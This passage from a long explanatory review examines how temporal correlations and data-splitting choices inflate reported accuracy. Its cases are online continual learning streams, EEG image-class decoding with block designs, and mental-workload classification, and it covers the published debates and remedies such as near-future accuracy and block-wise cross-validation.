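Hammoud and colleagues instead changed which images the network is tested on. Their measure, near-future accuracy, skips the next S images and tests on the one after that. If fₜ is the network after training on image t, its near-future accuracy over T steps is

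(1/T) × Σ [fₜ(xₜ₊₁₊ₛ) = yₜ₊₁₊ₛ],

where the bracket again counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With S = 0 this is ordinary online accuracy.

To choose S, the evaluator runs the blind classifier at increasing shifts and picks the smallest one at which it is about as accurate as random guessing. A much larger shift would also remove the help from recent labels, but the world might change enough over that distance to make the test images differ from the training images, and the measure is meant to reward networks that keep up with such changes. The chosen shifts, 256 for the landmarks and 16,384 for photo location, are both about 0.05% of the length of their stream, so gradual change over that distance should be small.

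On the landmarks, the networks trained on the newest images lost about 70 points, which would leave OverAdapt near 12%. The networks trained on random past images scored about the same as before, which moved them from behind to well ahead.

Hammoud and colleagues then compared five methods that all use all the past data. With plenty of computation, CosineFC did best, scoring 38% on the landmarks and 16% on photo location. It also kept 77% accuracy on the held-out landmark pictures. CosineFC comes from research on ordinary continual learning, which does not aim for fast adaptation. With computation for only one network update per batch, ACM led on the landmarks with 29%, and a version of OverAdapt that trains on random past images instead of the newest came second with 21%. On photo location, CosineFC and plain replay led with about 13%.

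In an appendix, Hammoud and colleagues tested training batches made up half of the newest images and half of random past ones. On photo location, classifiers trained on these mixed batches did at least as well under near-future accuracy as those trained on purely random batches, though they retained only about half as much. The newest photographs therefore seem to contain something that still helps 16,384 photographs later, when the blind classifier has no useful information left.

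Hammoud and colleagues also write in the appendix that it is unclear whether the metric definitively measures rapid adaptation. They say they removed only the correlations between labels, because correlations between images are harder to isolate. The choice of S depends on a very simple predictor, so a network that matches pictures by lighting or camera might still gain from albums at a distance where counting labels no longer works.

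### Whether the runs are a flaw

The runs in these photographs come from how people use a photo-sharing site, so a system that exploits them could be useful there. If somebody uploads forty pictures of a temple and tags them by hand, one after another, software that suggests the previous tag each time would save a lot of typing without needing to recognise temples.

Bornschein and colleagues go further and question whether data that change over time should have a test set at all. A set has no order, they argue, so testing on one assumes that the items are interchangeable. In their example of an epidemic, a model tested on random past days only has to fill gaps between days it has seen, which may be much easier than predicting next week. They prefer to score every prediction in the order the data arrive, and under that rule the runs are part of what a model should learn. The designers of the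 photo-location stream removed some of the short-term correlations in 2021, but according to Bornschein and colleagues, later work has mostly used the unfiltered version.

Online accuracy is a suitable measure when true labels arrive promptly, as they do for someone tagging photographs by hand, but not when a service's staff check the tags the next day. Testing S images ahead is equivalent to delivering every label S images late, so near-future accuracy is a realistic measure when labels come slowly.

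In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a network with replay on the photo-location stream in batches of 128 and delayed the labels. Its online accuracy was 20.2% with no delay, 15.8% with a delay of ten batches, and 11.7% with a delay of 100 batches, or 12,800 photographs. About half of the loss came in the first ten batches. We would expect this if the network had been benefiting from short runs, although a slightly out-of-date network would also lose accuracy.

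They also tried 12 published methods that learn from the newest photographs before the labels arrive, and none did better than waiting for the labels. Their own method trains on old labelled photographs that resemble the newest unlabelled ones. It recovered much of the lost accuracy, and on some streams all of it. Part of the loss therefore came from a real change in what people photographed, which a network can adapt to without fresh labels.

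Online accuracy is evidence of what share of the next items a system will get right if the items keep arriving in the same kind of order and somebody supplies each label at once. It doesn't show that the network recognises landmarks or has adapted to new ones. Near-future accuracy is better evidence for both, but it ignores anything useful that lasts for fewer than S images, such as a burst of pictures from a one-day festival. Retention shows whether the network can still recognise what it learned long ago. Publishing all three with the blind classifier's score lets readers see how much of the result depends on the order.

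### What researchers measured afterwards

At least one survey, *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024), defines near-future accuracy among the measures for online learning. Csaba and colleagues cited Hammoud and colleagues but kept online accuracy and added a delay. Near-future accuracy does not seem to have become standard by 2026.

*Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) reports average accuracy over all tasks and average forgetting. It divides CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, into tasks that the network learns one after another. It measures accuracy on separate test pictures for every task, so a network that only remembers the latest labels does badly. A network trained on the tasks in sequence with no protection against forgetting ended at 3.7%, compared with 49.7% for one trained on all the data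 together. The blind classifier's trick doesn't inflate this measure, but the artificial tasks lack the gradual changes that real photo streams contain.

*From Generic to Dedicated* (October 2026) adds learning accuracy, the score on each task immediately after the network has learned it. If the tasks contain different classes, a network can score well by answering only with classes from the latest task, much as OverAdapt did. The paper also defines final accuracy over all tasks, which would expose such a network. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (October 2026) tests on held-out samples from both the pre-stream data and the stream itself. This stops the network from copying the last label, but it may still benefit from the resemblance if held-out stream samples are close neighbours of training samples.

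*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) examines ways of adjusting CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, while it is in use and without any true labels. When the classes came in runs, most of the methods scored close to the unadjusted model. They did worse as the runs became more extreme, while two methods that label a whole batch of images jointly did better. In the most extreme ordering, one of these two, MOON, reached 71.02% and the other 53.51%. The paper recommends that future methods use patterns in the class order as evidence.

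No one reveals the labels in that test, so a blind classifier would have nothing to repeat. The advantage comes from seeing many images together. If most of a batch clearly shows dogs, a blurred picture in the same batch is probably a dog too. That inference is sensible if real images also arrive in such runs, but if they arrive mixed, the 71% would overstate how well the method works. An evaluator could check how much the result depends on the order by shuffling the stream and running the test again.

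## Reading image classes from EEG recorded in single-class blocks

The runs in the photo streams came from people's uploading habits, but brain researchers often create runs on purpose. In a block design, they show all the items of one class together, pause, and go on to the next class. A classifier meant to recognise what a person saw can then succeed by identifying which part of the recording its input came from. This is easy with EEG, the scalp recording used in some of the free-choice studies.

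The brain's response to a picture ends within about a second, but the voltages at the electrodes also drift slowly for unrelated reasons, such as changes in the skin. Suppose the voltage at one electrode started at zero and rose steadily by one unit a minute. A reading of 10 would then mean that ten minutes had passed. If the experimenter showed only pianos at that point, a classifier could answer "piano" even if the signal contained no response to the picture. Real drift goes up and down, so one electrode may give the same reading at several different times. But when 128 electrodes each drift differently, the same combination of readings rarely recurs.

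### Forty classes in forty blocks

In 2017 Concetto Spampinato and colleagues published an EEG study that used photographs from 40 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, including German shepherds, grand pianos and pizzas. Each of six people saw 50 photographs of a class in a single 25-second block, half a second per photograph, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. The experiment took about 1,400 seconds per person, divided into four sessions of ten classes with rests between sessions.

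The classifier was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a signal step by step and retains information from earlier steps. It received 440 milliseconds of EEG signal for each picture. The researchers used 80% of the pictures for training, 10% for choosing between versions of the network and 10% for testing. The network classified 82.9% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The best earlier result the researchers cited was 29%, on 12 classes.

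Although no picture was in both the training set and the test set, every test picture came from the same 25-second block as about 40 training pictures of the same class. If the split within each block was random, about 97% of the test pictures that were not at the ends of a block came immediately before or after a training picture.

### What the reanalysis ruled out

Li, Johansen and colleagues at Purdue University (2018) began their reanalysis, *Training on the test set?*, with the recordings and code that the Catania group had released. The original LSTM scored 93.7%, more than the published figure. A support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with flat boundaries and takes no account of time order, scored 94.0%. A one-dimensional convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the signal, scored 97.4%. The LSTM's design was therefore not the reason for the high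 accuracy.

They then cut the signal to a single millisecond per picture, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen, and the LSTM still scored 92.9% and the SVM 90.3%. The brain's response to a picture changes over hundreds of milliseconds, so a classifier that relied on that response should have done much worse with one random instant of it. The classifiers used something that was present all the time. With only the best eight of the 128 electrodes and 50 milliseconds of signal, the LSTM scored 66%. These results don't rule out a steady brain state related to the class, such as thinking about dogs for 25 seconds.

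A high-pass filter removes changes slower than a chosen frequency. After Li and colleagues applied one to the released recordings, with cut-offs of 5, 10 and 14 cycles per second (Hz), the LSTM's accuracy fell from about 93% to between 30% and 32%. About 60 points of that accuracy had therefore come from slow changes in voltage. The 2017 paper had described a filter that would have removed these changes, but Spampinato told the Purdue group by email that the description was a misprint. The remaining 30% was far above chance, and the filter alone can't show where it came from.

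Li and colleagues next kept training and test pictures in separate blocks. Because each person had seen each class in only one block, they trained the classifiers on five people and tested them on the sixth. All five classifiers scored between 2.7% and 3.4%, so they had learned nothing about the classes that carried over from one person to another. But EEG differs a good deal between people, and a classifier could fail on a new person even if it had learned something real about the other five.

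The most informative tests required new recordings. Li and colleagues showed one person the same 2,000 pictures twice, first in the original blocks and then with the classes mixed in random order. They kept everything else the same, including the 40 groups of 50 pictures and the ten-second pauses. The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers on these recordings, before and after a filter that passes only 14 to 71 Hz. Chance accuracy is 2.5% throughout.

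| Order of pictures | Labels | SVM, unfiltered | CNN, unfiltered | SVM, filtered | CNN, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class per block | Class of picture | 100.0% | 85.9% | 4.5% | 60.5% |
| Random | Class of picture | 2.7% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Random | Number of the block | 100.0% | 95.4% | 2.7% | 47.7% |

When the pictures were shown in random order, the classifiers could no longer identify their classes. The person, pictures, equipment and presentation timing were unchanged, so none of these explains the earlier success. The classifiers may have been relying on when each signal was recorded, or the brain's responses may be harder to tell apart when a different kind of picture appears every half-second.

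The last row of the table shows a direct test of the role of time. Li and colleagues took the randomly ordered recordings and replaced each picture's true label with the number of the block it appeared in. Each block contained a mixture of classes, so these labels had nothing to do with what the person saw. On the unfiltered signal, the SVM still predicted the correct block number for every test picture. After filtering, the CNN was right on 47.7%, so removing the slow voltages did not remove all the information about when a picture was shown.

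This relabel-by-block test shows that time alone is enough for a perfect score on the Purdue recordings. It can't show how much of the 82.9% came from time, because the 2017 recordings were made with other people in another laboratory.

Spampinato and colleagues also trained image-recognition software to reproduce the LSTM's numerical summary of the brain signals, and reported in 2017 that it worked nearly as well as ordinary software on a new collection of pictures. Li and colleagues tested this claim by replacing the summaries with one random code per class plus noise. Software trained on these codes scored 95.9% on 30 new classes, compared with 94.9% without this step. An arbitrary code for each class could therefore supply whatever the brain recordings had added.

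### The case for the 2017 recordings

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues in the Catania group replied to a longer version of the reanalysis, in which the Purdue group had recorded six people. Their reply, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), conceded that they had used unfiltered signals and that slow drift had inflated the 2017 score, but denied that drift explained all of it.

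They first filtered the 2017 recordings and ran the classification again. Accuracy was highest between 55 and 95 Hz (high gamma), where the 2017 network scored 21.8% and their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, scored 48.8%. They thought drift over minutes was unlikely to affect activity at such high frequencies. They added that other research links this activity to attention and visual perception.

Palazzo and colleagues based their second argument on the ten seconds of blank screen between blocks. If a classifier relied on when a signal was recorded, it should assign the blank-screen signal to the class shown just before or just after it. They counted either answer as correct, which made the chance level 5%. Four classifiers scored between 3.8% and 9.1%, and Palazzo and colleagues concluded that time had contributed very little.

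The test was a good idea, but the classifiers had trained only on periods when a new picture appeared twice a second. A blank screen puts the eyes and brain in a different state, so a classifier might fail to identify when a blank-screen signal was recorded even if it used recording time to classify the pictures. Six of the eight scores were also above 5%, and with more than 5,000 pieces of signal, a score of 9.1% is hard to attribute to chance.

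Palazzo and colleagues also repeated the random-order experiment with six people and 25 pictures per class. With the true classes as labels, four classifiers scored between 2.1% and 3.0%, so both groups agree that nobody could read the class from these short randomized recordings. With block numbers as labels, the scores were between 5.1% and 11.4%, at most nine points above the 2.5% they took as chance. (Their 1,000 pictures per person in groups of 50 would make only 20 blocks. If each block had its own label, chance would be 5% and the excess smaller still.)

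The limit of nine points depends on the classifier and the filter. When Palazzo and colleagues used the Purdue CNN with a 14 to 70 Hz filter on one person's data at a time, accuracy was 19.6% on block numbers, compared with 33.5% on the real classes in the 2017 recordings. With EEG-ChannelNet and everyone's data pooled, the figures were 15.8% and 40.5%. The time of recording alone could therefore account for between a third and just over half of the classifiers' margin over chance. This comparison is rough because the randomized recordings had half as many pictures and no breaks.

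The reply also criticised how the Purdue group ran its experiment. The Catania participants rested after every ten classes, about four minutes of pictures. The Purdue participants watched for more than 23 minutes without a reported break and had nothing to do but look. Palazzo and colleagues cite research in which attention to dull tasks fades in as little as eight minutes. An inattentive person's brain responds less to the pictures, so a classifier is left with mainly drift to learn from. The Purdue group also did not report tracking the participants' eyes, so it could not confirm that they were looking.

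To support this, Palazzo and colleagues compared how far the CNN's accuracy exceeded chance on signals that could reveal only the time of recording. The margin was 4.4 points on the blank screens from four-minute sessions, 17.1 points on their own 11-minute randomized recordings, and 50.3 and 61.9 points on Purdue recordings of 23 and 28 minutes. These figures come from two laboratories and tasks with different numbers of labels, so they can't isolate the effect of session length. Shorter sessions still plausibly have less drift, and the criticism is a sound reason not to apply the Purdue percentages to the Catania data.

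Palazzo and colleagues also objected that the random-order experiment showed pictures with no gap between them, so the response to one picture could run into the next. Randomly timed pauses would have prevented this. Their other objection was that the Purdue group trained a separate classifier for each person. Because drift differs between people, they expected pooled data to force a classifier to find something the people have in common. But pooling does not guarantee this, because a classifier could learn to recognise each person and then use that person's drift. Palazzo and colleagues themselves cite research that identified individuals from EEG with at least 95% accuracy.

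### Changing the order between two runs

Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues at Purdue responded by testing EEG-ChannelNet itself in *Confounds in the Data*. The network scored 65.0% on the unfiltered 2017 recordings with the original split and 2.6% on people it had not trained on. On unfiltered recordings of six people at Purdue, it scored 90% or more with one class per block, about 2% with classes in random order, and between 80% and 99% when they replaced the class labels with block numbers.

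Filtered signals matter more to the dispute, because the Catania group had already given up the unfiltered result. After filtering, EEG-ChannelNet scored only 3% to 15% on block numbers, while the CNN scored between 19% and 84%, depending on the person. Some classifiers could therefore still identify well when a signal was recorded. The Purdue group explains that the frequency content of EEG also changes slowly, so filtering can't remove the problem. The strength of fast activity may change over several minutes, for instance as neck muscles tense, and can then indicate the recording time even though each cycle lasts a few hundredths of a second or less. But these tests used the earlier filter, so they don't directly show where the 48.8% in the 55 to 95 Hz range came from.

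Ahmed and colleagues also found that timing can inflate accuracy even when the training and test data come from different runs. Five of the six people had gone through the block experiment twice, with the classes in the same order. Training on one run and testing on the other ensures that no block supplies both training and test data. On unfiltered signals, the scores were much lower than within a run, but one person's data still gave 42.3%, and two others' gave more than 25% with the better classifiers. The signal drift seems to follow a partly similar course in each run, perhaps because the person tires in the same way. A classifier can then learn how long after the start of a run each class appeared.

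One person also did a third run with the classes in a different order. When the group trained on one of the earlier runs and tested on the third, or the reverse, nearly every score was at chance, and the highest was 6.7%.

The third run also bears on the claim that blocks help the brain respond clearly, because it kept the blocks and removed only the link between the class and the time since the start. If looking at 50 dogs in a row produces a distinct "dog" signal, a classifier should recognise it from one run to the next, whenever the dogs appear, but the classifiers did not. However, only one person was recorded, watching without breaks, so the Catania group's objection about attention still applies.

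### Forty thousand pictures in random order

A failure to classify randomly ordered pictures might only mean that the classifiers had too few examples. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues therefore collected more data for *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*. They showed a Purdue participant 40,000 pictures, 1,000 from each of 40 classes, over ten sessions of about six hours each. This was 20 times as many pictures per class as in the 2017 study. Each picture stayed on the screen for two seconds, followed by a second of blank screen, which reduced the overlap between responses. They checked in every run that the man's brain was responding to the pictures. He rested after about every three runs, though each run still lasted 20 minutes.

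Of the eight classifiers tested, EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG, did best with 7.0%, followed by the CNN with 5.1% and the SVM with 5.0%. The other five, including the 2017 LSTM and EEG-ChannelNet, scored between 2.1% and 2.5%, which is no better than guessing. EEGNet gave about 2,800 correct answers, compared with 1,000 expected from guessing, so the signal does contain some information about the pictures. Its accuracy rose from 3.8% with a tenth of the recordings to 7.4% with half of them, then levelled off.

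Ahmed and colleagues concluded that reading one of 40 classes from a single EEG response was infeasible with the methods of the time. They described the problem with earlier designs as "the EEG signal encodes a clock". They listed 21 later papers that had used the 2017 recordings and regard all of them as affected. Their own result comes from one person, so it doesn't set a precise upper limit on accuracy for other people or better methods. But differences between people can't easily explain the gap between 7.0% and 82.9%, especially since the 7.0% came from far more training data.

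Averaging several responses to the same picture gives a clearer signal. Goyal (2026), in *Brain-to-Image Generation*, trained a network on one person's responses to thousands of pictures and tested it on 200 pictures of objects from classes absent from the training data. A link between class and time in the training data is of little use on such a test. Using the average of 80 responses to each picture, the network picked the right picture out of 200 on 12.8% of attempts across three training runs. Chance is 0.5%, and one of these networks scored exactly that when Goyal shuffled which recording belonged to which picture. With four responses per picture, accuracy was 9.0%. The same network scored between 1.0% and 5.0% on nine other people.

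### The same pictures in training and testing

Random order removes the clue from drift, but accuracy can still be inflated if the same pictures are used in training and testing. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examines a data set from Stanford University in which ten people each saw 72 pictures 72 times, in random order. The pictures fall into six categories, such as human faces, animal bodies and fruit. Of the 19 papers that tried to identify the category from these recordings, 18 tested their classifiers on new responses to the same pictures used in training. A classifier could then score well by recognising the response to one particular face, without learning what responses to faces have in common.

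To measure the effect, Kilgallen and colleagues trained each classifier on responses to 11 of the 12 pictures in each category, then tested it separately on other responses to those 11 pictures and on responses to the one left out. With six categories, chance accuracy is 16.7%. The table shows the results for the weakest and strongest of the eight classifiers they took from the affected papers.

| Classifier and labels | Pictures used in training | New pictures | Difference |
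|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, real categories | 39.8% | 35.4% | 4.5 points |
| ADCNN, real categories | 51.3% | 43.3% | 7.9 points |
| LDA, invented categories | 10.9% | 8.8% | 2.1 points |
| ADCNN, invented categories | 19.5% | 8.5% | 11.0 points |

The inflation was between 4.5 and 7.9 points for all eight classifiers and tended to be larger for the more accurate ones, which exaggerates the benefit of a newer method. ADCNN, a neural network, led LDA, a simple statistical classifier, by 11.4 points on familiar pictures and 8.0 on new ones. The classifiers still kept most of their accuracy on new pictures, unlike those in the block-design studies. Six broad categories that include faces are also much easier to separate than 40 kinds of object.

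Testing with invented categories works much like the relabel-by-block test. Kilgallen and colleagues made 12 groups, each with one picture from every real category, so the pictures in a group had no category in common. On pictures it had seen in training, ADCNN scored more than twice the chance level of 8.3%, so the usual procedure would have appeared to detect categories that don't exist. On new pictures it scored 8.5%, close to chance. The remedy is to keep all responses to a given picture in either the training set or the test set, and to rotate the pictures so that each is tested once.

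### Errors that follow the alphabet

A block design can also leave evidence in a classifier's errors. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that try to tell from EEG which letter a person is writing or imagining. Two of these studies had recorded all the attempts at each letter together. In one set of results, the errors clustered on letters next to each other in the alphabet, such as f and g. A classifier that had learned hand movements should mostly confuse letters with similar shapes. If the experimenters went through the alphabet in order, neighbouring letters were also recorded close together in time, so a classifier that relied on when each trial was recorded would tend to confuse them.

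Ravishankar and colleagues call the pattern consistent with a time shortcut. A stronger conclusion would require a record of the order in which people wrote the letters. The check is useful because it needs only the table of errors that many papers print, not the recordings. It can miss the problem if the classifier infers time so accurately that it makes few errors to examine, or if the blocks came in a random order that the reader doesn't know.

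Position in space can reveal which letter is being written, just as position in time can. In an earlier study that reported 94% accuracy, people wrote "HELLO, WORLD!" in the same row of boxes on every attempt. Ravishankar and colleagues gave a classifier only the part of the signal from sideways eye movements, and it identified 85.6% of the characters. When they trained it on the letter L from the first word only, it couldn't recognise the L in the second.

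They think better filtering won't solve the problem, because a classifier will almost always find some leftover trace in recordings with this flaw. They therefore made new recordings of four letters, L, V, O and W, in a mixed order. The best classifier identified the correct letter 41.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They also trained and tested on separate stretches of each recording, a precaution that studies of mental workload often lack.

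Their order is predictable in a different way. Every group of four attempts contained each letter once, and no letter came twice in succession. Someone who was told the correct letter after each guess could reach 54% accuracy without any brain signal, by ruling out the letters these two rules exclude. The classifier receives one attempt at a time, so it could gain a little from the order only if the signal from one attempt still held a trace of the one before.

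### The 2026 defence of blocks

Researchers still use the 2017 recordings, and some defend the block design. Abdelmagid, Yusuf and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroStream*, argue that showing one class at a time strengthens the signal relative to the noise because the person's attention stays on that class. Palazzo and colleagues had made the same argument, which has a basis in older brain research. They noted that people respond faster and more consistently when conditions come in blocks, and that anyone would notice 50 dogs in a row. Abdelmagid and colleagues also accept that blocks tie each class to a stretch of time, which makes the effects of class and time hard to separate.

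Abdelmagid and colleagues' network turns the signal into a video-like sequence of activity across the scalp. It scored 71.25% on the 55 to 95 Hz version of the 2017 recordings, with training and test pictures from the same blocks. They also ran 15 other networks on the same split, and all beat chance in every frequency range, with scores from 15% to 57%. They say that beating chance on this split is not by itself evidence that a network has read the response to a picture.

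Their comparison also helps explain why published accuracies for EEG-ChannelNet range from chance to 74.5%. They trained it three times on the 14 to 70 Hz recordings, changing only its random starting values. Two runs scored about 45% and the third 20%, so part of the disagreement between laboratories could come from random differences in training, whatever the recordings contain.

To find out how much of their own network's accuracy depended on when the EEG was recorded, they regrouped the pictures from the original 40 classes into ten new categories, so that each category covered several blocks instead of one. They tested the network first on new pictures from blocks it had trained on, and then on eight classes whose blocks they had kept out of training. Accuracy fell steadily as the link between label and block grew weaker. On the held-out blocks, the network did no better than always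 guessing the most common category.

Holding out whole classes is a hard test, because the network has to recognise a category in kinds of picture it has never trained on. It could fail even if the 55 to 95 Hz signal contains information about the pictures. But the 71.25% can't count as evidence of reading pictures, because the network did better than a fixed answer only on blocks it had already seen. The 2017 recordings can't easily settle the question, because each person saw each class in only one block. An experimenter who wants the benefit of blocks could show each person every class in several blocks, change the order each time, and test the classifier only on blocks it hasn't trained on.

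## Mental workload: random splits of continuous recordings

Researchers on mental workload try to tell from brain signals how hard somebody is concentrating, so that a cockpit or a car could adapt. They call such a system a passive brain–computer interface, because the user doesn't control it deliberately. The same recordings can give very different accuracies depending on how the analyst divides them into training and test data. In the dispute over reading image classes from EEG, the two laboratories argued mainly about the order in which people should see the pictures.

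People can't switch between high and low workload every half-second, so experimenters keep each condition going for a long time. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of one popular workload task in which a single condition lasted between 4 and 15 minutes. An hour in the laboratory yields only a handful of such stretches, far too few to train a classifier, so researchers cut each stretch into epochs of a few seconds and treat every epoch as a separate item.

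### How neighbouring seconds end up on both sides

Most researchers test these classifiers by k-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the items, divide them into k equal groups called folds, hold out each fold in turn for testing, and average the k accuracies. This makes good use of scarce data, and the result depends less on how any one split happens to fall.

But shuffling puts neighbouring epochs on both sides of the split, as probably happened with the pictures in the 2017 EEG study. If a researcher cuts a one-minute trial into 60 one-second epochs and uses ten folds, about 99% of the test epochs have an immediate neighbour with the same label in the training set.

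Block-wise cross-validation deals out whole trials instead, so all 60 epochs stay on the same side of the split.

### High accuracy on meaningless labels

White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, first compared k-fold with block-wise cross-validation on public EEG recordings of people watching videos that evoked different emotions. One collection, SEED, uses three- to four-minute film clips. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each epoch the most common label among the training epochs most similar to it, had to separate negative clips from neutral ones. It scored 90.9% with k-fold and 51.7% with block-wise cross-validation, where chance is 50%.

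White and Power then took half the clips of each emotion at random and gave all their epochs the other emotion's label. The labels were now unrelated to emotion, but all the epochs in a clip still shared one label. The classifier scored 92.1% with k-fold cross-validation, slightly more than with the real labels. When they shuffled the labels epoch by epoch, which also broke the link between label and clip, the classifier scored 50.1%.

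On the other collection, DEAP, which uses one-minute music videos, k-fold accuracy was 65–72% with real labels and 62–65% with meaningless ones. The inflation may be smaller because the trials are shorter, but DEAP also has more trials per emotion, which makes them harder to memorise.

Block-wise cross-validation on the meaningless labels usually gave about 50% accuracy, but only 41% to 48% on SEED. A likely cause is a version of the problem that alternating labels create in cross-validation. Two of each emotion's four clips had been relabelled, so when one clip was held out, two of the other three had the opposite label.

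### Comparing both methods with a reference accuracy

These results don't show which method comes closer to the truth. White and Power therefore recorded 12 people while they read, listened to a spoken text or rested, in trials of 5, 15 or 60 seconds. Each person did the tasks in random order and spent six minutes on each task at each trial length. All epochs were five seconds long, so every trial length gave 72 epochs per task, and only the number of epochs per trial differed.

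A five-second trial gives a single epoch, and the epochs before and after it may belong to any task. White and Power treated the accuracy on these trials as the true separability of the tasks. The table shows the results for distinguishing listening from rest, a difficult comparison, averaged over four ways of summarising the signal. The last column gives the results of k-fold cross-validation after they relabelled half the trials.

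| Classifier | 5-second trials (reference) | 60-second trials, k-fold | 60-second trials, block-wise | 60-second trials, k-fold, meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 64.4% | 74.6% | 57.4% | 67.5% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 65.0% | 75.1% | 58.5% | 68.9% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 61.4% | 71.8% | 54.0% | 69.6% |

With one-minute trials, k-fold accuracy was about 10 points above the reference and 17 to 18 points above block-wise accuracy. The largest excess over the reference was 15.2 points, where k-fold gave 78.0%, the reference was 62.8%, and block-wise cross-validation gave 51.5%. The abstract's figure of "up to 25%" seems to be this excess as a share of 62.8%. With 15-second trials, k-fold accuracy was two or three points above the reference, and block-wise accuracy was within a point of it.

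Reading was much easier to tell from rest, with a reference accuracy between 91% and 94%. Even with one-minute trials, k-fold accuracy was within about one percentage point of the reference. The classifiers could still use the shortcut, since they scored 67% to 71% on meaningless labels, but it added little because the real difference was so clear.

Block-wise accuracy on one-minute trials was 6 to 7 points below the reference for listening and 4 to 6 points below it for reading. This is probably because the 60 training epochs per task came from only five trials in the block-wise test, compared with 60 separate trials in the reference. The classifier could easily have learned to identify the task from features peculiar to those five minutes.

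The reference is itself an estimate, because someone who has just begun to listen may be in a different state from someone who has listened for a minute, and so the two trial lengths may differ in true separability. White and Power recommend reporting both accuracies, along with the k-fold accuracy on relabelled trials. They add that block-wise testing is closer to real use, in which a device trains on earlier recordings and then classifies data from a new period.

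### A split that changes the winner

Researchers could still use random splits to choose the best classifier if the splits raised every classifier's accuracy by the same number of percentage points. Schroeder and colleagues used three data sets, with 74 people in all, to test whether they do. Participants did an n-back task, watching a series of letters or digits and reporting whether each matched the one n places earlier. A larger n puts more load on memory. The classifiers used two-second epochs to distinguish between two levels of n, so chance accuracy was 50%.

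Schroeder and colleagues divided each person's data into three blocks and compared four classifiers. They differ in how much they adjust to the training data:

- Broadband RMDM summarises how the signals at the electrodes vary together and picks the class with the closest average. It has nothing else to tune.
- Narrowband RMDM does the same in four frequency bands, after choosing the eight most useful electrodes for each band.
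- PSD-LDA measures the signal's power in each band at each electrode, keeps the 18 most useful measurements and draws a linear boundary.
- FBCSP also keeps 18 measurements, but first works out which combinations of electrodes best separate the classes.

| Classifier | Trained on first block only | One block held out | Ten folds in recorded order | Ten shuffled folds | Shuffled folds minus held-out block |
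|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband RMDM | 59.4% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 4.3 points |
| Narrowband RMDM | 65.7% | 67.4% | 72.7% | 74.6% | 7.2 points |
| PSD-LDA | 62.5% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 73.3% | 7.9 points |
| FBCSP | 65.9% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 85.2% | 15.4 points |

The inflation was more than three times as large for FBCSP as for the simplest classifier. The abstract's figure for FBCSP, a difference of up to 30.4%, is the upper end of a confidence interval. The average gap between the splits with the highest and lowest accuracy was 19.3 points. Keeping the epochs in their recorded order reduced the inflation only a little, because ten folds cut across three blocks and most test epochs still came from a block that was partly in the training set.

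When the two workload levels were close together and the classifiers were trained on only the first block, narrowband RMDM beat all the others. With either kind of ten-fold split, FBCSP beat narrowband RMDM. A researcher who relied on the random split would therefore have chosen a classifier that did worse in conditions closer to real use.

The amount of training data also differs between the splits. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) describes controlling for this by giving the shuffled test training sets of the same size as the time-ordered test's, and counting only the remaining difference as leakage. The n-back figures allow a rough version of this comparison. Going from one training block to two raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on the equivalent of 2.7 blocks, yet FBCSP gained another 15 points with shuffled folds, far more than the extra data can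 explain.

A random split doesn't always inflate accuracy so much. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo (2026), in *fNIRSAtlas*, tested ten classifiers on 23 tasks recorded with near-infrared light, which tracks blood oxygen through the scalp. When they held out blocks of consecutive trials instead of shuffled ones, average accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 58.6%, and only the sixth- and seventh-ranked classifiers swapped places. They shuffled whole trials rather than slices of them, and had filtered out slow drift beforehand.

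Readers often can't tell which kind of split a study used. *Reproducible machine learning research in mental workload classification using EEG* (Demirezen, Taşkaya Temizel and Brouwer, 2024) reviewed 59 studies. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 93% of those studies named their cross-validation method, but only 25% gave details of how they split the data.

### What other splits remove and what they cost

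*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) advises splitting data along the boundaries of sessions, blocks or people. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, tested the effect of such a split using EEG electrodes fitted to ten watermelons. They recorded each watermelon for more than an hour, then labelled the recordings as though the watermelons had taken part in published experiments. With the emotion labels of DEAP, a small neural network scored 88.7% on randomly split epochs, where chance was 25%. When they kept each continuous segment entirely in the training set or the test set, the network scored 24.7%.

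Block-wise splits reduce the variety of the training data, as White and Power's one-minute trials showed, and they can leave the test folds unbalanced. In Mäkelä and Ruotsalo's comparison, most of the drop in accuracy came from four tasks, which also had the most uneven mixture of classes in their test folds. *CoupleFlow* (2026), a study of decoding which of two speakers a person is attending to, reports that splitting within trials had inflated the accuracy of earlier decoders by 16.7 to 31.5 points. It also gives an extreme example of imbalance. On one data set, a split that put each story entirely in training or entirely in testing left only one class per listener in each test fold, so the test of which side the person was listening to was meaningless.

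If researchers have to divide a single stretch, they can discard the data just before and after the cut. *CrossPT-EEG* (2024) shows why this helps. Participants saw pictures of one category in a row, and the classifier trained on the earlier pictures and was tested on the later ones. Accuracy was clearly higher on the first few test pictures, which were closest to the training data, and then levelled off. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026) leaves a gap of 352 samples between training and test blocks, twice the length of the window each prediction uses.

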